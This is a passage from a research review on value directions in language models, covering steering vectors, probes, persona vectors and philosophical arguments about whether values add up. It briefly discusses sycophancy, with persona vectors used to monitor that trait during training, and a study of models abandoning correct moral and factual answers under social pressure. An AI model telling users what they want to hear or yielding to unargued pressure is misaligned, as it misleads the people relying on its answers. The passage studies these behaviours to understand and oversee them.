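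The vectors extracted from English also worked in other languages. Han and colleagues tested them on questionnaires in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, and the average gains across the five languages were 1.74 and 2.21. The vectors are therefore unlikely to merely promote certain English words, but they might promote words in many languages. The part of the achievement vector found only in instructed answers also made the Russian word for "achievement" more likely.

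That part of each vector carries more than the value. Han and colleagues had linked it to following instructions in general, and the way they built the vectors suggests why. Every instructed answer came from a model that had been told to hold the value, so subtracting the answers that did not express it from those that did partly compares obeying an instruction with ignoring it. The difference between the instructed and spontaneous vectors was also similar across all ten values, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.476, and a component shared by values as different as benevolence and power can't be specific to either.

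On the English questionnaire, adding only the part of the value direction unique to instructed answers raised scores by 1.31 points, while adding only the part unique to spontaneous answers raised them by 0.23. In free text, the effects were nearly the same, at 0.52 and 0.57. This may be because obedience raises questionnaire scores more than it raises free-text scores. The part unique to spontaneous answers also made the model's vocabulary more varied, while text written with instructed vectors tended to repeat a few keywords such as "goals" and "growth".

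In 2025, Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They used a different comparison to find each vector. They instructed a model to show the trait, then to avoid it, and subtracted the second set of average activations from the first. Both sets of answers follow an instruction, so much of the effect of obedience should cancel out. They also used the vectors to monitor models during training, where movement along a vector was correlated with a change in the trait. A value vector with the same property would be useful for oversight even if nobody steered with it.

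### Pushing only as far as a probe requires

Jin and colleagues calculate a separate strength for each activation. Their method, ConVA, uses a probe with weights *w* and constant *b*, and adds just enough of the value vector to bring the probe's probability up to a target *P*₀:

α = (log(*P*₀ / (1 − *P*₀)) − *w · h* − *b*) / length of *w*

The probe from earlier has *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = −1. With a target of 0.9, the text at (0, −1) needs a push of 4.0, which moves it to (2.4, 2.2). The text at (3, 1) needs a push of only 0.6, and the text at (5, 3) already exceeds the target, so the method doesn't change it. A separate classifier checks whether the prompt relates to values, and if it doesn't, the model runs unsteered.

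For each of Schwartz's ten values, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions that set the value against something else. Three people graded a sample of Llama-2-7b-chat's replies and judged that the model put the value first in 79% to 87% of cases with ConVA, 47% to 52% with a difference-in-means vector of fixed strength, and 30% to 43% with an instruction in the prompt. ConVA's replies were almost always fluent, but about one in seven of the difference-in-means replies was not.

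ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who rejected the value. This is good evidence that the vectors influence what the model writes, since the steering had to overcome an explicit instruction. Both ConVA and the methods it was compared with were less successful with power than with other values.

### Concrete choices and abstract descriptions

Zhang and colleagues steered six models along their probes' directions and found that the effect depended on the task. Steering towards a value such as equality made a model answer yes more often when asked whether a concrete event was relevant to that value. It also shifted the model's choices between two courses of action. But for abstract descriptions of the value, the average answer stayed near 50% at every steering strength. The researchers suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors" that steering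 can't easily move.

A simpler explanation is the choice of texts. Half of the abstract descriptions clearly concerned the value and half clearly didn't, so even without steering the model gave nearly all of them a probability of "relevant" close to 0 or 1. Steering barely changes probabilities that extreme. If it adds 1 to the log-odds of "relevant", a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, but a probability of 0.9975 rises only to 0.9991. Zhang and colleagues had removed texts with such extreme probabilities from the concrete tests but not from the abstract one. The comparison would be fairer if it used abstract descriptions with less extreme probabilities, or if it reported changes in log-odds.

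Judging an event relevant to equality is also different from caring about equality, since a committed opponent of equality might find it relevant everywhere. The choices between actions are better evidence about values, and steering did change them, mainly where the unsteered model was undecided.

### Readable but unused

Steering shows what happens when someone alters an activation, but not whether the model normally relies on the same information. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied that question by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They wrote a sympathetic and a condemning account of each of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of account with 92% accuracy in the base model and 97% in the tuned one.

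In the tuned model, switching from the condemning to the sympathetic account raised the log-odds of a "Yes" verdict against "No" by an average of 12.18, which multiplies the odds by almost 200,000. Although the base model held the information, the average change in its log-odds was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

Tuning appears to have partly aligned the direction separating sympathetic from condemning accounts with the direction that favours "Yes" over "No". At layer 25, their cosine similarity was 0.31 in the tuned model and 0.04 in the base model. Interventions on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, supported this interpretation. Neutralising ten heads reduced the average shift in the tuned model from 12.18 to 5.04, while neutralising ten heads chosen at random left it almost unchanged.

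"Unused" may be too strong a word for the base model. It was trained to continue text and may not have read the prompt as a request for a verdict. A sympathetic account surely affects how it would continue the story. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and Yu and colleagues could steer the questionnaire answers of many base models, sometimes more easily than those of the tuned versions. Still, the result is a clear case in which we can infer nothing about a particular decision from a probe's 92% accuracy.

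It also shows that even a distinction as simple as sympathetic versus condemning may take several directions to control. At layer 20 of the tuned model, removing the single yes-or-no direction reduced the effect of the framing by 20%. Removing the four main directions along which the accounts differed reduced it by 76%, compared with 23% for the best of 20 random sets of four. *Shingeki no Features*, a related study of 40 of these dilemmas, steered along the average difference between the accounts and recovered less than 5% of the gap in verdicts.

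### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose a model's answer depends on 2*h*₁ + *h*₂, a weighted sum of two activation values. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 2) raises this sum by 2, although the two vectors are at right angles. Both would pass a steering test, but the answer responds most strongly to a different direction, (2, 1). The optimised vectors in *Steering Geometry* changed a model's choices without reproducing Schwartz's circle, and they too may differ from the directions to which those choices respond most strongly.

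*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports the same thing for ethical theories. In 13 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, each of six moral systems had its own direction within a small shared subspace that governed what the model endorsed. But one system's direction could partly substitute for another's, so steering with a "duty" vector might work by raising approval in general. Shi tested for this when steering between rules and consequences. The effect depended on how a question was framed, so a general increase in approval could not explain all of it.

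Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, use two directions at each layer to control the balance between utilitarian and duty-based reasoning. The user sets a weight for each theory, and the method makes the smallest change that gives the activation the corresponding scores. On real-life dilemmas, the models' answers followed the chosen weights. Yuan and colleagues could also strengthen one kind of reasoning by blocking the pathways for the other, without adding a vector. Control over behaviour is therefore compatible with several accounts of how the model stores its values.

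### Unreliable effects from one input to the next

An average gain can hide many failures. One method in *Steering Geometry* achieved a gain of about 12 percentage points. A gain of that size could mean that 12% of the answers changed, all in the intended direction, or that 30% changed in the intended direction and 18% in the other.

In 2024, Daniel Tan and others measured the effect of steering on each question separately. The effect varied greatly, and for some behaviours steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on a large share of the questions. Part of the variation came from irrelevant features of the test, such as whether the answer matching the behaviour was labelled A or B. A developer who relied on the average effect would not know which conversations the vector had made worse.

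*Do No Harm? Navigating and Nudging AI Moral Choices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes steering two versions of Llama 70B on moral dilemmas. Framing the choice as letting many people die to avoid harming one, instead of harming one to save many, changed both the answers and how far steering could move them. Steering moved the answers of the newer version, Llama 3.3, less than those of Llama 3.1.

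Graders also add noise. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several language models score the same texts from −10 (against a value) to 10 (for it). The scores for a single text spanned 7.1 points on average, and for 48% of texts they differed in sign. Rewording the instructions changed a score by an average of 3.6 points. Having the models rank texts instead of scoring them reduced sign disagreements to 29%.

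Steering studies avoid some of this noise by using the same grader for steered and unsteered replies and averaging over many of them. The comparison is then unaffected if the grader is equally generous to all replies. But a grader that gives higher scores to replies containing value words would consistently favour steered replies, and averaging would not remove that error.

### The cost to general ability

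Steering with full vectors lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models Yu and colleagues checked, within the range of strengths they used for their main results. At twice that strength, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.2 points. The sparse features, which changed questionnaire answers more, could also lower MMLU scores more. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B they lowered the score by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 or less for the full vector. The tuned Qwen3-30B scored only 26% before any steering, about what guessing would score on four-choice questions, so the test could not have detected a loss in that model. Its questionnaire answers, which the researchers read from probabilities in the same way, may not mean much either.

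These losses are small partly because Yu and colleagues altered only one token at one layer. ConVA alters every token at most layers. Without its gate, Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy on four MMLU subjects fell from 47.6% to 27.2%, close to chance. With the gate, accuracy was 45.5%.

The gate limits the damage by switching the steering off, so it does not help when a question both concerns values and requires knowledge. For example, a family asking about end-of-life care needs accurate medical information, but the model is being steered when it answers. Jin and colleagues did not test general ability on such questions. It is also hard to separate questions that concern values from those that don't, since one of the four subjects they chose as unrelated to values was business ethics.

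Chen and others found a similar loss of ability with persona vectors. Steering a finished model away from a bad trait lowered its MMLU score. Steering a model towards the trait during training, then removing the vector, worked better and reduced ability much less. The added vector supplied the trait, so training did less to push the model towards it.

Steering toward one value can also affect others. Jin and colleagues found that the vectors for security and self-direction pointed in similar directions in Llama-2-7b-chat, though Schwartz's theory treats the two values as opposed, so adding either vector would raise the model's score on both. In preliminary experiments on steering several values at once, they could not make the text reflect the weight assigned to each.

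### A higher score without a new value

Steering tests mostly measure whether a model expresses a value, not whether the value guides it when acting on it requires a sacrifice. When asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays instead of more personal ones, the unsteered Llama-2-7b-chat offered pros and cons. When steered with ConVA, it called the traditional ones "a source of joy and connection". This reply put tradition first, which is what the grader was checking for. But a model could give the same reply if it had only become more inclined to praise whatever tradition the user brought up.

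*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures the gap between a model's judgment and its actions. The model first reasons about which option another person, Dana, should choose in a situation. The researchers then put the model in the same situation and record what it does. They count a gap when its judgment consistently favours an acceptable option but it usually acts against the norm. The paper concludes that post-training determines whether models act on their own judgment. Some of the gap could arise because the model can reason before it judges but has to act with the first token it produces.

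The same comparison would work for steering. If an honesty vector changed what a model recommended to Dana but not what the model did in her place, it would have changed what the model said about honesty but not how honestly it acted. None of the four steering studies made this comparison.

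## Linear readouts, additive values and moral conflict

A common objection to value directions is that human values are nonlinear. Honesty matters more in some situations than in others, and in a few it does harm. This objection could be aimed at either of two claims. A model's score for a text is linear in its activations if it is a weighted sum of activation values:

*V* = *w · h* + *b*

The score is additive in values if it is a weighted sum of separate amounts of honesty, care, loyalty and so on:

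*V* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *b*

Here each *s* measures how far an act realises one value, and each weight stays the same in every situation. Philosophers' arguments that value is nonlinear count against additivity. They hardly count against linear readouts, because the model computes the activations *h* through many nonlinear steps.

### Wholes, contrasts and reasons

G. E. Moore argued in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole "organic" when its value differs from that sum. In his example, a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or no value, and awareness by itself often has little value too, as when someone is aware of something dull, but awareness of a beautiful object has great value.

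In *The additive fallacy*, Shelly Kagan (1988) criticised moral arguments that assume an act's status is "the net balance or sum" of separate contributions (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). One example is James Rachels's argument about two men who each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One does so, while the other finds the cousin already drowning and stands by. Their conduct seems equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan objected that this follows only if a morally relevant factor makes a difference in every pair of otherwise identical cases. If factors can also change one another's weight, killing could be worse than letting die in most cases but not in this one.

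Researchers who build value vectors from matched pairs of texts run a similar risk. If honesty is the better choice in every pair, the vector captures what honesty contributes in situations like those, but honesty may contribute something different in other situations.

Moore held that a part keeps the same value in every whole, and that any extra value belongs to the whole. Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons, set out in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), goes further. On this view, a consideration that favours an act in one case may have no force in another, or may even count against it. In one of Dancy's examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library.

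In simple cases, the two views lead to the same formula. Let *x* and *y* be features that are either present (1) or absent (0). Moore would write

*V* = *ax* + *by* + *cxy*

where *c* is the extra value of the combination. A holist would write

*V* = (*a* + *cy*)*x* + *by*

where *y* changes the weight of *x*. Multiplying out the brackets turns the second formula into the first. A model's scores could therefore show that two features interact, but not which philosopher has the right explanation.

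### When preferences fit a sum

Decision theorists have worked out when a sum can represent someone's preferences. The main condition is separability, which Schwarz explains in *Is value additive?* If replacing one component with another improves one situation, the same replacement must improve every other situation. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that an additive scale exists if at least three components matter, every group of components is separable from the rest, and preferences vary continuously.

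Choices between gambles require a stricter condition, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Suppose someone assigns a value of 0 to a friend who is neither loyal nor honest, 1 to a friend with just one of these qualities, and 4 to a friend with both. The two qualities reinforce each other, but a sum can still represent the ranking, because the square roots of these values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which match the number of good qualities each friend has.

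Now suppose the person must choose between two coin tosses. The first yields a friend with both qualities or a friend with neither, for an average value of 2. The second yields a friend who is only loyal or a friend who is only honest, for an average of 1. Both tosses offer even chances of loyalty and of honesty, so their expected value under an additive utility would be the same, yet this person prefers the first. Taking square roots no longer helps, because both tosses would then average 1 and the scores would not reflect that preference.

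This matters for AI training because reinforcement learning usually maximises a model's average reward over many replies, so the result depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

### The friend and the murderer

Some interactions remain under any rescaling. Immanuel Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where the intended victim is hiding. Most people disagree, and think one should tell the truth to a friend but lie to the murderer.

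Let *x* be 1 for telling the truth and 0 for lying, and let *m* be 1 if the person asking is a murderer and 0 if it is a friend. An additive score has the form

*V* = *ax* + *bm*

With the friend, telling the truth scores *a* and lying scores 0, so *a* must be positive. With the murderer, telling the truth scores *a* + *b* and lying scores *b*, so *a* must be negative. No fixed weight on honesty fits both cases. Rescaling *V* cannot help, because the swap from lying to telling the truth improves one situation and worsens the other. An interaction term solves the problem:

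*V* = 2*x* − 5*xm*

| Who asks | Truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 2 | 0 |
| Murderer | −3 | 0 |

A defender of additivity can reply that the first formula left out the victim's death. Let *d* be 1 if the victim dies and 0 otherwise. Then

*V* = 2*x* − 5*d*

gives the same four scores. Honesty has a weight of 2 in both cases, and the death outweighs it in one of them. The interaction has moved into the facts, since the victim dies only if the person asking is a murderer and hears the truth (*d* = *xm*).

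This reply assumes that honesty still counts for something when a murderer asks, whereas a holist might say it counts for nothing. Both views recommend lying to the murderer, but they differ when less is at stake. Suppose a thief asks where a neighbour keeps a bicycle, and losing the bicycle has a value of −1. On the additive view, telling the truth scores 2 − 1 = 1, which is better than lying. On the holist view, honesty adds nothing here, so telling the truth scores −1 and lying is better. Many people would lie to the thief too, and a defender of additivity could account for this by adding another feature, such as whether the person asking has a right to the truth.

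### Saving additivity with a longer list

Schwarz recommends this kind of repair in general, arguing that when values fail to add up, the description has left out something that matters. For example, Schwarz likes cycling and likes music, but dislikes listening to music while cycling, because it is then impossible to focus on either. The description left out that Schwarz also cares about being able to focus.

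The repair works for another view associated with Kant, that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses Graham Oddie's solution, which replaces happiness with "just deserts", meaning that a person is happy if virtuous and unhappy if vicious. Virtue can then count for 2 points either way and just deserts for 1:

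| Person | Virtue | Just deserts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | +2 | +1 | 3 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| Vicious and unhappy | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Vicious and happy | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Brown proves that adding up the values of a situation's parts can reproduce any assignment of values to complete situations, provided the parts can be of any kind. But the construction needs as many parts as there are situations. Ten yes-or-no values can combine in 1,024 ways, so it would need 1,024 parts. Many of the parts are also odd. For example, one part of being virtuous and unhappy is not being both virtuous and happy.

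Additivity therefore rules out very little unless the list of values is short and fixed in advance. The claim that a handful of directions can capture human values depends on this stricter version, which rules out a great deal. Someone who adds "right to the truth" and "just deserts" to the list whenever a case goes wrong may keep additivity but end up with more than a handful of values.

In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling argues that even honesty and justice, two of the best candidates for basic values, don't combine by addition. In one case, a witness must say whether a defendant plotted against the state. Saying yes is right only if it is both honest (the witness saw the plotting) and just (the state is legitimate). In the other case, an exam office swaps the marks of two students with the same name, and the student who gained finds out. Either honesty or justice alone would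 be reason enough to tell the other student.

Write 1 if an act has a value and −1 if it lacks it, and let an act be right when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero. In the witness case, an act with only one of the two values is wrong:

*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0 and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding these gives 2*b* ≤ 0. In the exam case, an act with only one of the two values is right, so the same addition gives 2*b* > 0. No constant *b* satisfies both inequalities, whatever the weights.

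The constant could stand for other considerations, which may differ between a courtroom and a conversation with a friend. Keeling assumes that these balance out in both cases, and concedes that the examples won't convince everyone. Still, the examples show that knowing how honest and how just an act is may not be enough to judge it.

### One direction can express an interaction

A reward model is a model that scores replies, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. A common design takes a language model and replaces its word-predicting layer with a single weight vector:

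reward = *w · h* + *b*

The reward is then a score along one direction, but it need not be additive in honesty or harm. Suppose an earlier layer computes

*n* = max(0, *x* + *m* − 1)

which is 1 when someone tells a murderer the truth and 0 in the other three cases. If the final activation is (*x*, *n*) and the weight vector is (2, −5), the reward is 2*x* − 5*n*. This reproduces the table for the friend and the murderer exactly. The nonlinear step happens before the readout, which only has to add the results.

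Machine learning researchers have known about this division of labour for decades. In the murderer example, an act is right if the speaker tells the truth or the person asking is a murderer, but not both. Keeling proves that no weighted sum can pick out the right acts, and notes that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described the same limit for simple neural networks in 1969. A network with an intermediate layer can pick them out.

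The objection that values are nonlinear therefore doesn't rule out a linear readout. But this also makes the claim that values form a direction much less informative. Any scoring rule that a network computes with a weighted sum as its last step is a direction in its final layer, even a rule that rewards cruelty or an even number of commas, so the existence of a direction doesn't show that human values are simple. It would be more informative to find that an ordinary language model already contained a direction that matched people's verdicts, and that a few labelled examples were enough to locate it.

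The reply also doesn't show that the model has computed the right interactions. If its activations contained *x* and *m* but not *n* or anything equivalent, no weight vector could give all four verdicts. Training the whole model could create *n*, but only if *n* helped it fit the training data. If honesty was the better choice in every training example, the rules *V* = 2*x* and *V* = 2*x* − 5*n* would fit equally well, and a model that had learned the first rule would be wrong only in cases where a murderer asks, which the training data didn't test.

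A researcher could test for an interaction by scoring four versions of a text:

*I* = *V*(truth, murderer) − *V*(lie, murderer) − *V*(truth, friend) + *V*(lie, friend)

An additive score gives *I* = 0, and the toy reward model gives −3 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −5. A value far from zero shows that the features interact in the model. Comparing *I* with people's judgments over many situations would test whether the features interact in the model as they do in those judgments.

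Steering with a fixed vector reintroduces the original problem, because adding α*v* to the final activation changes the reward by α(*w · v*) for every text. If *v* is an honesty vector and the reward rises, it rises by the same amount for telling the truth to a murderer as for telling it to a friend. Adding the vector at an earlier layer allows later layers to make its effect depend on the situation, though not necessarily in a sensible way.

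### Fifteen kinds of dilemma

Reblitz-Richardson studied how a model represents conflicts between moral foundations. Claude wrote 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of six foundations. Each had a matched neutral sentence. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

For each pair of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on OLMo-2 1B's activations to tell the dilemmas from the neutral sentences, then measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane containing the two foundations' directions. The measure, *S*, is the squared length of the direction's projection onto that plane. It is 1 if the direction lies entirely in the plane and 0 if it is at right angles to it.

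At the best layer for each pair, *S* averaged 0.118 for planes made from the two foundations in the dilemma. It averaged 0.044 for planes made from two foundations that the dilemma did not involve, and a random direction would give about 0.001. Choosing the best layer inflates the 0.118 figure. Averaged over all layers, *S* was 0.091 for the matching planes and 0.039 for the others, and the matching planes scored higher at every layer. Results were similar for a larger model (0.090 against 0.032 at the best layers) and for one that routes each token through a few of many subnetworks (0.118 against 0.045), but all three models come from the same family.

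The overlap is real but small. If a dilemma direction has the same cosine similarity *a* with both of its foundations, and the foundations have a cosine of *c* with each other, then

*S* = 2*a*² / (1 + *c*)

With *S* = 0.091 and *c* around 0.25, *a* is about 0.24, roughly the similarity between the directions for two different foundations. By this measure, a dilemma between care and authority is about as similar to care as fairness is.

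About 90% of each dilemma direction lies outside the plane, and the other foundations account for little of the rest. Projecting the dilemmas onto the space spanned by all six foundations raised the average share captured only from 0.091 to 0.109. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remainder encodes the conflict itself, such as a sense of tension or trade-off.

Differences in style could also explain much of it. The foundation probes were trained on plain statements and the dilemma probes on short narratives. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped all 21 directions by similarity, the six foundations formed one cluster and the dilemmas another. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this separation to style. It vanished when the comparison used only the part of each direction that lay in the space of the foundations.

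Noise could explain another part. Each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on random resamples of these pairs and counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with the original was above 0.7. All but one of the 240 combinations of dilemma type and layer passed, but this test is easy to pass. If the directions were differences between averages, even pure noise would score about 0.7, because each resample reuses many of the same examples. Trained probes may behave differently, and their success on held-out dilemmas suggests that they contain more than noise.

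Noise lowers *S* considerably. Suppose the true dilemma direction lay in the plane, midway between its two foundations, but noise made up half of the squared length of every estimated direction. All the measured cosines would then be half their true size. With a measured cosine of 0.26 between the foundations, *S* would be about 0.30 instead of 1. A result of 0.12 is therefore compatible with a much larger true overlap, though probably not a complete one.

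Stories in which two foundations agree would help separate these explanations. For example, a nurse might relieve a patient's pain by following protocol. If the directions for such stories had just as large a remainder, the remainder would have little to do with conflict.

Comparing the dilemmas with one another avoids the difference in style. At the layer with the largest difference, pairs of dilemma types that shared a moral foundation had a mean cosine similarity of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for pairs that shared none. Shared vocabulary could explain some of this, since stories about care may often mention patients and pain. Still, this is better evidence that the model builds its representation of a dilemma partly from the concerns involved.

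The two foundations in a dilemma usually contributed about equally to the part in the plane. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the model represents the tension between them rather than a judgment it has already made. But the probes were trained to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text, and Claude wrote every dilemma to involve two foundations. Equal contributions therefore show that the text is about both concerns, but not how the model would choose between them.

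For the same reason, the experiment does not directly test whether value is additive. Even if every dilemma direction had lain entirely in its plane, the model might still have judged the dilemmas by a rule in which care and authority interact. To test additivity, researchers would have to vary the strength of each concern and measure the model's verdicts.

### Concepts that need a plane or a curve

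Some concepts don't fit on a single line. In 2024, Joshua Engels and others found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months of the year on another. They intervened on two models and showed that both use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They call a feature irreducibly multi-dimensional if it cannot be split into parts that vary independently or never occur together.

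One score is not enough to identify a day on such a circle. If Monday is at the top and the score measures height, then Tuesday and Sunday have the same score. A second direction, at right angles to the first, distinguishes them.

Values might need more than one dimension when the best amount of a trait lies between two extremes. Aristotle described courage as a mean between cowardice and recklessness. Suppose cowardice, courage and recklessness score −1, 0 and 1 on a model's boldness direction. A linear readout of that score alone can never rank courage highest, because it always puts courage between the other two.

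The model could solve this by placing the three on a curve, with a second number equal to the square of the first:

- cowardice (−1, 1)
- courage (0, 0)
- recklessness (1, 1)

The direction (0, −1) now scores courage at 0 and both vices at −1, so a curved arrangement can make a value easier to read with a linear probe.

This one direction is enough to recognise courage, but it works less well for steering. Adding (0, −1) to recklessness gives (1, 0), which is off the curve and which the model may never have produced from any text. The shift needed to reach courage depends on where the activation starts. It is (−1, −1) from recklessness and (1, −1) from cowardice.

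No one knows how many moral concepts have this kind of shape. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that near-perfect linear probes do not rule such shapes out, since a probe can succeed while missing further structure. Refusing harmful requests is closer to a value than the days of the week are. Researchers first found that a single direction controls refusal in many models, but in 2025 Tom Wollschläger and others found cones of directions, spanning several dimensions, that also control it.

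### Adding value vectors together

The simplest way to steer towards two values is to add both vectors:

*h*′ = *h* + α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂

Adding one value's vector also changes the score on the other value unless the two vectors are at right angles, but a researcher can correct for this. For example, if the care and authority vectors each have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.26, adding 1.07 times the care vector and subtracting 0.28 times the authority vector raises the care score by 1 and leaves the authority score unchanged. Yuan and colleagues' method for balancing two ethical theories also adjusts two scores together.

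This correction controls the scores, but the model's behaviour may not change to match, as Jin and colleagues found when they steered several values at once. Teun van der Weij and others reported in 2024 that merging steering vectors for several behaviours into one vector mostly failed, while adding the separate vectors at different places in the model was more promising.

*Geometry of Values* combines vectors in a model's weights instead of its activations. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before some further training:

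τ = weights after training − weights before training

The study uses 12,000 dilemmas, each with two options, that set honesty against justice, justice against autonomy, or autonomy against honesty. With no instructions about which value to prefer, GPT-5-mini consistently favoured honesty over autonomy in English and four other languages. Two small Llama models tended to pick whichever option came first. Further training removed this tendency and raised their accuracy above 98%.

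Training on such dilemmas teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to prefer a value. The study therefore removed the part of each task vector that overlaps with a vector for general instruction-following. Arithmetic on the remaining parts produced a model with the opposite preference. This suggests that a preference between two values can be separated, at least partly, from the skill of answering the questions.

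Reversing a preference is an easy test of vector addition, because one value should always take priority. The cases of the friend and the murderer are harder, because honesty should take priority in only one of them. A stronger test would use dilemmas in which the stakes determine whether honesty or autonomy should take priority, and check whether a sum of vectors could give the right answer in both kinds of case.

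## Whether a direction keeps its meaning across contexts

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to break a promise to meet a friend for lunch. The answer should change if they had stopped to help at a car crash, because that fact is morally relevant. It should stay the same if they only add that most people would see nothing wrong with breaking the promise, since the act is the same. People disagree about whether the answer should change if the person asks in another language or comes from a community with stricter ideas about promises.

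A value direction can respond to all three kinds of context and still keep its meaning. For example, a promise-breaking direction might reasonably score the lunch lower when there was a crash. But a given score should indicate the same thing in every setting, and a given push should have the same kind of effect.

Answers can change even when a direction meets this standard. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering "wrong" are

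2*s* − 3*n*

where *s* is the text's score on the promise-breaking direction, and *n* is 1 if the user remarks that most people see nothing wrong and 0 otherwise. With *s* = 1, the remark lowers the probability of "wrong" from 0.88 to 0.27, although the score and its effect on the log-odds are the same as before. Most studies of context measure only answers, so they bear on directions indirectly.

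### When the circumstances change

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started with dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each dilemma in up to three ways. One version spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as family. After a manual review, the collection contained 302 dilemmas.

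The researchers gave 22 models the original and rewritten versions 60 times each, varying the question format and answer order. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule after each kind of rewrite, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had rarely broken rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

People shifted too, but in a different pattern. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the largest shift (12 points) came from making the victims family or friends, and the smallest (8 points) came from spelling out the benefit. Most models responded most strongly to spelling out the benefit. When a dilemma included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were at risk, people shifted a lot but models hardly shifted. The rank correlation between GPT-5.1's shifts and people's across the dilemmas was between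 0.03 and 0.11. With only 20 dilemmas, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, so the survey could have missed moderate agreement.

It is less clear than in the car-crash example that the verdicts should have changed. Only the version with family members changes a fact. The other two only emphasize some of the existing events, so a perfectly consistent judge might give the same verdict. Even the family version might not justify a different verdict, since under some moral theories a stranger's life counts as much as a relative's. The study also had no morally irrelevant rewrites for comparison, so some of the shift might come from adding any text at all.

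Sauter and Schirmer then looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each dilemma *i* they computed how far the rewrite had moved the activation:

*u*ᵢ = *h*(rewritten) − *h*(original)

The average cosine similarity between shifts from different dilemmas was only 0.20 for the stated benefit, 0.20 for vivid suffering and 0.13 for family. If a change such as "the victims are family" had the same representation everywhere, it would produce a shift in the same direction in every dilemma.

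A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose each shift has length 1 and consists of a part *m*, common to all dilemmas, and a part specific to one dilemma:

*u*ᵢ = *m* + *e*ᵢ

If the specific parts are at right angles to *m* and to one another, the cosine between any two shifts equals the squared length of *m*. By this measure, about a fifth of each shift is common to all dilemmas for the first two kinds of rewrite, and about an eighth for the family rewrites. Averaging 106 shifts, as the researchers did, would still recover the common part well, giving a cosine of at least 0.97 with *m*. A common direction therefore exists, but it accounts for only a small part of how a change of circumstances shifts the model's activations in any one dilemma.

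The shifts also depended on the question format. For the same dilemma and rewrite, shifts from two formats had an average cosine of 0.20 to 0.50, depending on which formats were compared. Choosing between options A and B is morally no different from writing out the preferred action, so this variation is harder to justify than variation between dilemmas.

To steer the model, Sauter and Schirmer averaged the shifts, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the rewrite had made the model more willing to break the rule. They then multiplied this average by strengths from −5 to 5 and added it to the model's activations on 32 held-out rewritten dilemmas. The model became steadily more willing to break rules as the strength rose, and they conclude that steering can increase or decrease the model's sensitivity to context.

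Their own control experiment points to a different conclusion. Sensitivity to context is the gap between a model's answers to the two versions of a dilemma, but the main experiment steered only the rewritten version and compared it with the unsteered original. In the control, the researchers added the same vectors to the original dilemmas:

| Kind of rewrite | Rise in rule-breaking per unit of strength, rewritten dilemmas | The same, original dilemmas |
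|---|---|---|
| Benefit spelled out | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Suffering described vividly | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Victims are family or friends | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |

If a developer applied one of these vectors to every conversation and increased its strength, the gap between the two versions would stay about the same or shrink slightly. The vectors seem to make the model more willing to break rules whether or not the victims are family. The weighting makes this likely, because it favours dilemmas in which rule-breaking had increased. So the vectors have a fairly stable effect across these two contexts, but "context sensitivity" is the wrong name for it.

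### When only the wording or the social pressure changes

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured how often nine models changed an answer when the prompt added that experts, or most people, favoured the other one. The prompts gave no argument for the other answer. The researchers used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, the collection that Xu and colleagues used for their probes. They summarised each model's behaviour with a ratio:

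*A* = share of wrong answers corrected after a helpful nudge / share of right answers abandoned after a misleading nudge

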